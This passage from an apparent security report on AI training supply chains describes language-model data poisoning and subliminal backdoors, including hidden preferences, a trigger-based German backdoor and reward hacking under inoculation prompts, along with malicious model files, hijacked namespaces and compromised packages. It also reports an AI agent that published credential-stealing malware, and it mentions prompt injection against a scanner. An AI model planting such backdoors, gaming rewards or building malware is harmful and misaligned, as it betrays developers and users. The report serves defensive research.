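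The instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. Learning to reproduce those numbers pulls the student's parameters towards the teacher's. If both models started from the same parameters, the student can also acquire the preference. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, one sufficiently small training step on any output of such a teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the text is about.

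The effect also occurs with ordinary sentences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested faithful paraphrases and found that student models' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Removing the obvious words does not reliably prevent the effect. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a preference survived after the researchers removed the name of the preferred thing from the training labels.

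Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They worked mainly with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to a model's parameters instead of the parameters themselves. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) as in training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% baseline. The effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Clarke and colleagues got a related effect when they trained all the parameters, but in most runs it faded as training went on. The effect is therefore clearly unstable, but it may not be just an artefact of LoRA.

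Another limit is that the two models must share a starting point. In the original work, traits largely failed to pass between different model families. A developer that trains a new model on the output of its own earlier one may meet this condition, but a company that buys answers from an unrelated model usually would not.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is not a dependable protection. The researchers used a teacher model to write short, ordinary-looking answers with a hidden preference for a chosen person, country or religion, then trained student models from other families on them. They measured success by asking the students to name their favourites. With Ronald Reagan as the target, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen3-14B and 74% on Llama-3.1-8B. With Catholicism, the figures were 12% and 40%. Students trained on clean data scored zero.

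Draganov and colleagues applied 11 defences to the data, and none consistently stopped the attack. One defence used a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked to filter the answers, and another used a different model to rewrite every answer. Audits of the finished model sometimes revealed the attack, but did worse when the liking appeared only after a trigger.

Most of these datasets contained only poisoned answers, which unusually favours an attacker. The attack's success also depended on the poisoned share of the data, unlike in the pretraining experiment, where 250 documents were enough at every model size. This suggests that a developer could protect itself by mixing in plenty of data from other sources.

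### When clean data makes poisoned data stronger

Clarke and colleagues found that mixing in clean data can have the opposite effect. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. After filtering, the training examples contained no German. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on 5,000 of these examples. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German.

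They then added 100,000 number sequences that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. The extra training time did not explain the change, because training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned examples produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

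In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the student could connect German with either. The clean examples contain the task without the name, and their answers are not in German, so the student learns to connect German with Michael.

Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The fraction L of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

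L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The researchers treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, partly because it cannot explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without any clean data.

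They also tested a more worrying behaviour, reward hacking, which means gaming the rule that scores a task instead of doing the task properly. In a safety technique called inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour with a system prompt that explicitly asks for it, hoping the model will not show it without that request. After training on reward hacking examples with such a prompt, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When these examples made up only a fifth of the data and the rest were normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 15.7%. It was 4.5% under the normal prompt, so a test that used only the normal prompt would have missed the problem.

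This evidence is weaker than the German result because each setting had three runs, the researchers reported each run's highest rate during training, and a language model judged which answers were misaligned.

The kind of clean data matters a great deal. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number sequences with general instructions and answers removed the effect, while replacing half only reduced it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), placing clean answers under the same prompt as the bad ones weakened the unwanted behaviour in every setup. This fits Clarke and colleagues' explanation, because the clean answers show the student the trigger without the trait.

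Apart from a small image classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and trained them almost entirely with LoRA. Qwen3-8B also needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the German backdoor, regardless of how much clean data there was. The same thing could happen without an attacker, because some developers distil several specialised models into one. If one of these teacher models has an unwanted trait, that teacher's subject could act as the trigger, and the other teachers' output would serve as the contrasting clean data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify the source before mixing data, but they have not tested this.

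Researchers created the unwanted traits in all these experiments, so it has been "shown only in the laboratory" that harmless-looking model output can be harmful to train on. The experiments cannot show whether anyone has deliberately poisoned a real developer's post-training data.

### Looking for the trait instead of the text

Since reading the data is not enough, some researchers look for changes in the student. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limit how far the student can move in the direction associated with a trait during training. In one test, this cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. Developers distil a model to gain its abilities, so *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) judges defences by how much of the wanted ability they keep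 as well as how much of the unwanted trait they remove.

A developer often doesn't know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues designed a method for this case. The suspect teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each. The skills that the copies learn vary from task to task, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change every copy in much the same way. The method estimates the direction of this common change as

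û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by the inverse of S plays down directions in which the copies disagree.

The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see what the model starts to talk about. In tests, a model with 7 billion parameters began to mention its hidden animal preference in answers to unrelated questions. Reducing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance. Egan and colleagues have shown this only for animal preferences. Their calculation also always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret the result.

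*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that developers could record which model wrote each piece of data and test that model directly for unwanted traits. This would be simpler than searching the student model's parameters, but it depends on accurate records, and a contractor who passed off a model's answers as their own would have a reason to hide which model they used.

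## Dataset and model files that run code when opened

Some dataset and model file formats can store code that runs when the file is opened. An engineer who opens such a file just to try it out gives a stranger's code access to everything the engineer can reach from that computer. This damage can happen before any training, whereas web pages and purchased answers can change a model only through training.

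Most of the public evidence concerns Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories there. A repository is a folder that holds a model's weights, configuration, documentation and sometimes code, and anyone with an account can publish one. Developers who load these files make two benign-input assumptions: that opening a file only reads it, and that a name on the site still belongs to its original owner.

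### How opening a file can run a program

Most machine-learning software uses Python, which includes a module called pickle for saving objects. Pickle can save almost anything a program holds in memory because it writes a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. When someone loads the file, Python follows the instructions in order. It keeps unfinished pieces in a pile called a stack, and each instruction takes its inputs from the top of the stack and puts its result back there. The item on top at the end is the finished object.

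Most of the instructions in a pickle file only create simple things such as numbers and lists. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky ones into three kinds: those that import a function by name from the software on the machine, those that run an imported function with values from the file, and those that alter existing objects. Harmless models need these instructions to rebuild their more complicated parts. An attacker can use them to run a function that executes system commands, and Python will run it before the engineer has a model to inspect.

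Pickle files can run code when opened by design, so there is no bug to fix. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PickleBall* that people have publicised the danger since 2011. Pickle spread anyway, and popular libraries such as PyTorch, the main framework for building models, used it to save models.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores a model's weights as blocks of numbers, with a short header that gives each block's name, shape and position. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and nothing in the file can make it import or run a function. GGUF, a 2023 format designed for loading and running language models quickly, also restricts files to a fixed set of fields. Neither format protects against a backdoor trained into the weights.

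To run a model, the loading library needs both the model's weights and the code that combines them. For common designs, the library already has this code, and a configuration file names the design and gives details such as the number of layers. A new design needs new code, which its developers put in the repository as Python files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that without those files, every user would have to write the missing parts again. The files run with the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts, even if the repository keeps its weights in safetensors.

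### What users believed the "trust remote code" switch guaranteed

Hugging Face's transformers library, which many developers use to load models, has a setting called trust_remote_code that is off by default and must be turned on before the library will run a repository's own Python files. According to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, people assumed that with the setting off, the library would use only its own code, so any model was safe to load. Companies wrote policies against turning it on, and automated checks searched their code for it.

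Siddiq and colleagues found custom loading code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%), including those of some well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1. They also read just over 600 online discussions of the switch that allows this code to run and of its PyTorch equivalent. Many users thought that turning the switch on only let the library load a model's metadata, and others confused it with choosing a particular version of the model.

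Most of the custom code appears to be carelessly written at worst. The researchers ran several code-analysis tools on the files that could run during loading, and the most common findings were poor coding habits. A search for known malware signatures mostly matched harmless file formats and produced no clear evidence of malware. But as of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five sites in the study with documented automatic scanning of uploads, and none ran custom code in a sandbox.

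Dataset repositories also used to be able to include a Python script that fetched and arranged the data, which Hugging Face's datasets library would run. Hugging Face removed this feature in July 2025, in version 4.0 of the library. Dataset makers now have to use formats such as CSV and Parquet, which store tables. According to a reply in an undated forum thread, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, Hugging Face had turned off its online preview for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it". The reply gives no details, but it suggests that people had exploited the assumption that dataset scripts are harmless.

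Removing the feature protects only people who upgrade. In another thread, *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, a user asked how to load an old dataset and was advised to install an earlier version of the library. Uploaded datasets can also cause trouble in other ways. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which began with an uploaded dataset.

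### CVE-2026-4372

On 4 June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in the transformers library (CVE-2026-4372) that let a model run code on a user's machine even with the switch off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

The untrusted input was the model's configuration file, a list of names and values. Such a file cannot run by itself, but its effect depends on what the library does with each value. The transformers library let the file change some internal settings that its developers had never meant outsiders to control. A malicious file could therefore make the library fetch code from Hugging Face and run it, and the switch did not apply to that code. The model then loaded normally, with no warning.

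Pluto Security traces the flaw to version 4.56.0, released on 29 August 2025. It reported the problem on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released a fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability among routine repairs, but not its severity. The catalogue entry appeared 81 days after the fix, on 24 May. Until then, developers could install the fix but had little reason to hurry. Nearly three months after the fix was released, the vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

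The number of people at risk is unclear. Developers and their automated systems downloaded vulnerable versions about 232 million times in the 187 days before the fix. But the flaw worked only on machines that also had an optional package called kernels, which was downloaded about 1.7 million times in the same period. Both figures include repeat installations, so neither is a count of users. Tenable's *CVE-2026-4372* lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but Pluto Security says that versions before 4.56.0 did not contain the faulty code. Pluto Security proposed a severity score of 9.6 out of 10, and Hugging Face lowered it to 7.8.

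Pluto Security demonstrated the flaw with its own test model. The assumption that a model cannot run its publisher's code with the switch off is graded "shown on a live system by researchers" because transformers was a very widely used product.

The fix stops configuration files from changing two internal settings and makes the switch apply to code from outside Hugging Face's own collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of the settings a file is allowed to change, because a list of forbidden settings works only if someone thinks of every dangerous one in advance.

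That criticism looks reasonable given how often this kind of flaw has appeared. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another one in transformers 5.2.0. When loading a LightGlue model, the library read the switch from the model's own configuration file and used that value instead of the user's choice. PyTorch's restricted loader is meant to run only functions on an approved list, but in April 2025 researchers disclosed that a malicious pickle file could get past it and run other code. Pluto Security concludes that developers should treat loading a model as running its publisher's code, whatever the settings.

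### Malicious models on Hugging Face

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation on Hugging Face (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). Its publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys developers use to log in to servers.

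The imitation reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before the company removed it. HiddenLayer considers these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked computer-generated. The number of people who ran the script is unknown and probably far below 244,000. The trending list also had a benign-input assumption, since it ranked the repository as if the interest were real.

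Neither safetensors nor the switch would have prevented this attack, because victims ran the script themselves. They had reason to trust it, since it appeared to come with an OpenAI model that thousands of others had already downloaded. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories from another account, several of them named after popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, Antipov (October 2026) reported that fake copies of models such as Qwen2 were mining cryptocurrency on users' machines. One of the most popular fakes contained no model.

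ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog uncovered in November. An AI agent running on GPT-5.4 published a fake Llama model designed to steal the credentials of anyone who loaded it with the switch on. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. The same account later uploaded a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no other victim.

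Düzgün's scan found malware in GGUF files, even though GGUF is a data format. Every GGUF file includes a chat template, a pattern that the program running the model applies to each prompt. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a remote-control program for Windows in the file and used the template to make the model print a command that would unpack the hidden program. Opening the file did not start that program; a person or a coding agent had to run the command. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total, and these downloads are the "victims" in Düzgün's title. Five is a tiny share of more than three million repositories, but the scan would have missed any malware that it did not recognise or that Hugging Face had already removed.

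Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier research in which malicious pickle files on public sites stole credentials and gave attackers remote control of machines. The assumption that opening a model file only reads it has therefore failed in practice. Public reports rarely identify anyone who lost data this way, so it is hard to tell from them how much harm these files have done.

### How common pickle is, and how often scanners fail

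Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 44.9% contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only as pickle. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an increase in monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025.

Qin and colleagues found a much lower share, 9.3%, in 10,023 repositories that met a similar popularity threshold. They looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas the earlier study included older ones, so the difference from its 44.9% does not show a fall across the site. The lower figure does suggest that publishers of new models mostly choose other formats. Even so, the pickle files in the newer group included models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

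Pickle also remains in use alongside safer formats. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old file in place for people whose software requires it. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of recent models that included a pickle file just to record the training settings.

Scanners are the most widely used protection. They examine a pickle file without loading it, usually by comparing the functions it imports with lists of safe or dangerous ones. Hugging Face runs several and shows the results beside each file. But in 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found malicious model files that had passed Hugging Face's scanner, and two studies have since measured how often such tools fail.

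The table below combines results from two studies. Kellas and colleagues tested the tools in the 2025 rows on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Qin and colleagues tested the tools in the 2026 rows on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models. PyTorch's restricted loader and PickleBall block files during loading rather than scanning them beforehand.

| Test | Tool | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
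|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ModelScan | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| 2025 | ModelTracer | 47.6% | 0% |
| 2025 | PyTorch's restricted loader | 0% | 37.7% |
| 2025 | PickleBall | 0% | 20.2% |
| 2026 | ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| 2026 | PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% |
| 2026 | Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| 2026 | DITTO | 0% | 0.7% |

The two results for ModelScan are not independent, because most of the malicious files in the 2026 test came from the 2025 test. The 2026 rates leave out files that a tool could not scan. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has a 0% miss rate in the table, but it could not scan seven malicious files that earlier researchers had built to get past scanners. Counting those as misses would raise its rate to at least 7.6%.

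False alarms also weaken the protection, because people learn to ignore warnings. Of the recent popular files with a scan result displayed on Hugging Face, about a third were labeled "caution" and 21 were labeled "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a general-purpose Python function in a normal way. An attacker could use the same function for harm, so a scanner that checks only function names cannot distinguish harmful uses from normal ones.

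The restricted loader stopped every malicious file but also blocked more than a third of the harmless ones. In a larger sample, Kellas and colleagues estimated that 15.4% of popular pickle-only repositories contained a model that the loader could not load. Some library maintainers disable it so that their users' models will work. PickleBall, the researchers' own tool, is designed to block fewer harmless models. It analyses a library's source code and draws up a separate list of permitted functions for each kind of model.

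DITTO, from Qin and colleagues, traces what a file would do without carrying out the risky steps, then asks a language model whether the result looks like ordinary loading. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the other scanners. DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model. When the researchers replaced their default model with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that would have done little damage. The language model also reads text the attacker wrote, so a prompt injection could mislead it. DITTO withstood the one attempt the researchers describe, but they accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed.

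### Names that change hands

A model's address on Hugging Face is its publisher's account name and the model's name. Programs often load a model using this address alone. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after someone deletes an account, anyone can register the same name and publish a different model at the old address.

Developers may notice a deleted account because programs that use its models stop working. They are less likely to notice if the publisher first transferred the models to another account, as might happen when one company buys another. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the programs keep working. If the publisher later deletes the old account and a stranger registers the name, the stranger's model replaces the redirect.

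Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services whose catalogues include models from Hugging Face. They found listed models whose publishers had deleted their accounts, registered one of the freed account names for each service, and uploaded models containing code that would connect back to them. Deploying these models through the catalogues gave them access to the cloud environments running the models. On Google's service, this was an isolated container with limited reach, while on Microsoft's it gave them initial access to the user's Azure environment. They removed the code afterwards.

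The assumption that a name still belongs to its first holder is therefore graded "shown on a live system by researchers". Google heard about the problem in February 2025 and now checks its catalogue daily, blocking models whose publishers have disappeared. These checks do not protect the thousands of open-source projects in which Saraf and Balassiano found addresses that a stranger could claim.

Developers can protect themselves by requesting an exact version of a model, identified by a hash. The request then fails if a new owner has replaced the files. Developers can also keep their own copy, which later changes on Hugging Face do not affect.

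The same problem affects the small web apps that people host on Hugging Face to demonstrate their models. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 deletions of such apps in 30 days in spring 2025. It also found nine outside websites that still embedded deleted apps whose addresses a stranger could take over and use to run code in the sites' pages. The researchers consider nine a minimum.

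## Software packages and the systems that fetch them

A developer can load a stranger's model without running the stranger's code, at least when the loading library works as intended. That option doesn't exist for software packages, because people install them to run the code inside.

### From a list of names to installed software

Suppose a training project comes with a text file that lists six packages. An installer, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript, checks the package registry for the available versions of each. If the file gives an exact version, the installer fetches that one. If it gives only a name or a minimum version, the installer normally fetches the newest compatible version. Each package has its own list of packages it needs, so the installer looks those up too, and continues until no names are left.

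Installing a package can itself run code. Some packages have to compile parts of themselves or adjust settings on the machine, so installers let them include a script that runs during installation. Python also reads certain files every time it starts, whichever program the user runs. A malicious release of the LiteLLM package exploited this in March 2026. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the release was enough to trigger the malicious code, even if no program ever used the package.

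Many installations happen on build machines, where CI workflows may set up the same project from scratch many times a day with nobody watching. A package that runs there can usually read the build's publishing keys and other credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which attackers steal credentials from people who install one package, use them to publish malicious versions of other packages, and then steal more credentials from the people who install those.

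Developers who install packages this way make three benign-input assumptions: that a package's name leads to the right author, that the next version will come from the same author as the last, and that a security scanner is itself safe to run. Attackers have exploited all three, so the grade for each is "broken in an incident".

### PyTorch's nightly builds in December 2022

PyTorch's maintainers publish a "nightly" build for people who want changes before the next stable release. In December 2022, the nightly builds for Linux needed a package called torchtriton, which the maintainers kept in their own package index. They had not registered the name on PyPI, and an outsider registered it there. When pip found the name in both places, it installed the copy from PyPI.

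Between 25 and 30 December, anyone who installed PyTorch's Linux nightly build with pip also installed the outsider's package. According to its maintainers, the package copied files from the machine, including the SSH keys that developers use to log in to servers. Someone who claimed responsibility described it as security research, but the people whose files it copied had not agreed to take part. The stable releases were unaffected.

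The outsider did not need to break into any of PyTorch's systems, because PyPI gives a name to whoever registers it first and the maintainers had assumed that a name they used would lead to their own package. The maintainers then renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI. Language models that write code have since created a similar opening by inventing package names that anyone can register.

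### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library and server that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of the cloud environments in Wiz's data. A LiteLLM server often stores a company's keys for several AI services, which makes it valuable to a thief. But Trend Micro found that the campaign that reached LiteLLM in March 2026, run by a group known as TeamPCP, targeted developers' tools in general rather than AI specifically.

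One of those tools was Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to Akamai, TeamPCP had stolen an access token from the Trivy project about three weeks earlier. On 19 March the group used it to point 76 of the 77 version tags of the Trivy component used in CI workflows to malicious code. A tag is a label, such as "version 0.30", that points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough access can point it to different code.

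LiteLLM's build system ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the build always fetched the newest version without checking it against a known hash. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name two further causes: all of LiteLLM's build jobs shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read those passwords as well as the code, although a scanner has no use for them.

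On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions contained a program designed to collect cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets.

Accounts differ on how long these versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI, which removed them from circulation, says 2 hours and 32 minutes and counted more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the download count better. PyPI puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 15 to 20 million installations a week, or at most about 2,000 a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce no more than 80,000 downloads, even if every installer had chosen a malicious version. CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* gives a lower count of 46,996 downloads, but over 46 minutes, which would be only part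 of the time PyPI reports.

PyPI also used these numbers to estimate that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version and so accepted the newest one. Its count works out at about 780 malicious downloads a minute, compared with about 1,700 installations a minute in a normal week. The estimate assumes traffic was normal that morning. Neither per-minute figure is a count of people, since a single company's build system can download the same package hundreds of times.

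A bug in the attackers' malware helped expose them. The malware kept starting new copies of itself until it used up a computer's memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon traced a frozen computer to the newly installed package. PyPI received the first of 13 reports 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Without the bug, the package might have stayed available longer.

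The malicious versions of LiteLLM did not affect customers who ran its official Docker container image, which pins the versions of its dependencies. People who had never chosen to install LiteLLM could receive it through another package. CryptoSlate reports that 2,337 packages on PyPI depended on LiteLLM and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the two releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of CI pipelines. The headline presents the exposure as certain, but the article does not. Even if the malware could have read a credential, a criminal may not have used it.

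The victim most relevant to AI development is Mercor, which hires specialists to write and grade training data for AI companies. Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise affected it. There is no public evidence that anyone changed training data there, so this case does not raise the grade for poisoned vendor data.

### The leaked key behind the October compromise

LiteLLM paused releases for a week and rebuilt its release system with help from outside investigators. The new system, announced as "CI/CD v2", ran security scans in isolation and used separate repositories for testing and publishing. It also stopped using long-lived passwords to upload to PyPI. These changes dealt with the causes Dholakia and Jaff had named.

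Seven months later an attacker got in another way. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally included a master key in a file in a public repository. The key gave access to an experimental system for running coding agents. The company soon noticed, removed the file and identified the key as one to revoke, but never revoked it.

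The attacker used the key on 10 October. The agents only needed permission to propose code changes, but LiteLLM had given their system a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of its GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's powers. The attacker used the token to take control of every LiteLLM repository, then stole tokens from two engineers. Two-factor login did not prevent this, because this kind of token comes from a session that has already passed the check.

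On 21 October the attacker made LiteLLM's release system take its code from a lookalike repository, whose owner's name differed from the real owner's by a hyphen. The system then published version 1.107.0. Normally, an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office has to approve each release. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker had enough stolen tokens to act as both engineers. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax the rule anyway.

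LiteLLM wrote in a later summary that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version. The October attacker didn't need a publishing password, which the March changes had made harder to steal.

According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the package appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The malicious Docker images stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Customers who used the public Docker images were also exposed, unlike in March.

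The malware collected login files for AI development tools as well as the usual cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026). It could also extract the keys stored in a LiteLLM server. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the owner's expense.

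As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this release, and the attacker was still unidentified. Australian police have charged two men who they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March compromise.

### Malicious packages at OpenAI and other AI companies

Companies that train leading models install many of the same packages as everyone else. On 31 March 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM compromise, attackers hijacked a maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

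OpenAI disclosed that one of its CI workflows had downloaded and run a malicious version of the Axios library. The workflow had access to the certificate that OpenAI used to sign its macOS apps, including ChatGPT Desktop and the coding agent Codex. Macs check such certificates to confirm who made an app, so a thief could have used this one to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI concluded, based on the timing of the malware's run and other factors, that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, but replaced it anyway. The news outlet Axios, which is unconnected with the library, adds in *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) that OpenAI had not seen anyone misuse the certificate.

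According to an unofficial summary, *Pin GitHub Actions Deps to Avoid Axios Supply Chain Attacks*, OpenAI's signing workflow followed a movable tag instead of naming an exact version of the code, and it had no minimum age for new packages. If this is right, OpenAI made much the same mistake as LiteLLM had made with its scanner.

In May, attackers compromised TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries. Sharma, in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, counts 84 malicious versions across 42 packages. Two OpenAI employees' devices were among those affected. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it observed unauthorised access and attempts to steal credentials in a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could reach.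 The attackers took some credentials.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. OpenAI replaced its signing certificates again and asked Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. The lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI's logs would have recorded such activity, which outsiders cannot judge. Grafana Labs, another victim, gave Mandiant investigators access to its logs, and they found no evidence of tampering with the code Grafana delivers to users.

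TanStack was part of a wider campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that the campaign produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, which the French company Mistral AI publishes for developers who use its models. In November someone released a malicious version of agent-framework, Microsoft's library for building AI agents. AI companies are therefore exposed both as users of others' packages and as publishers of their own.

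The harm these companies and their investigators have described is mostly stolen credentials. An intruder on a machine that publishes models could in principle replace a model with an altered copy, but there is no public evidence that this has happened to a leading developer's model through a compromised package.

### What a provenance attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of a package's hash and the repository and workflow that built it. To check a download, a user computes its hash, compares it with the one in the record and verifies the signature. The user also has to check that the repository and workflow are the expected ones, because anyone can obtain a valid attestation for a package built in their own repository.

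SLSA, a public framework for securing software builds, ranks attestations partly by how hard they are to forge. Level 3 requires the build service to keep its signing keys out of reach of the build's own steps, which should prevent a malicious build script from forging an attestation.

An attestation can expose a package that never went through the normal workflow. According to LiteLLM's initial evidence, the March attackers uploaded their files directly to PyPI. If the project had already been issuing attestations and users had required them, the malicious versions would have failed the check. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the LiteLLM compromise of early 2026 as a case where a legitimate build system signed malicious output, but LiteLLM's account of the March attack does not support this. Cesarano and Monperrus's description fits the October release much better.

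TanStack's attestations attracted attention because they appeared to have failed. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* says the malware could reportedly create valid SLSA Level 3 attestations. ThaiCERT is relaying others' findings, but the way the packages were published makes the report credible. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that the attackers' code took over a machine in TanStack's own release system while it was building a release, and that they had not used a stolen npm password.

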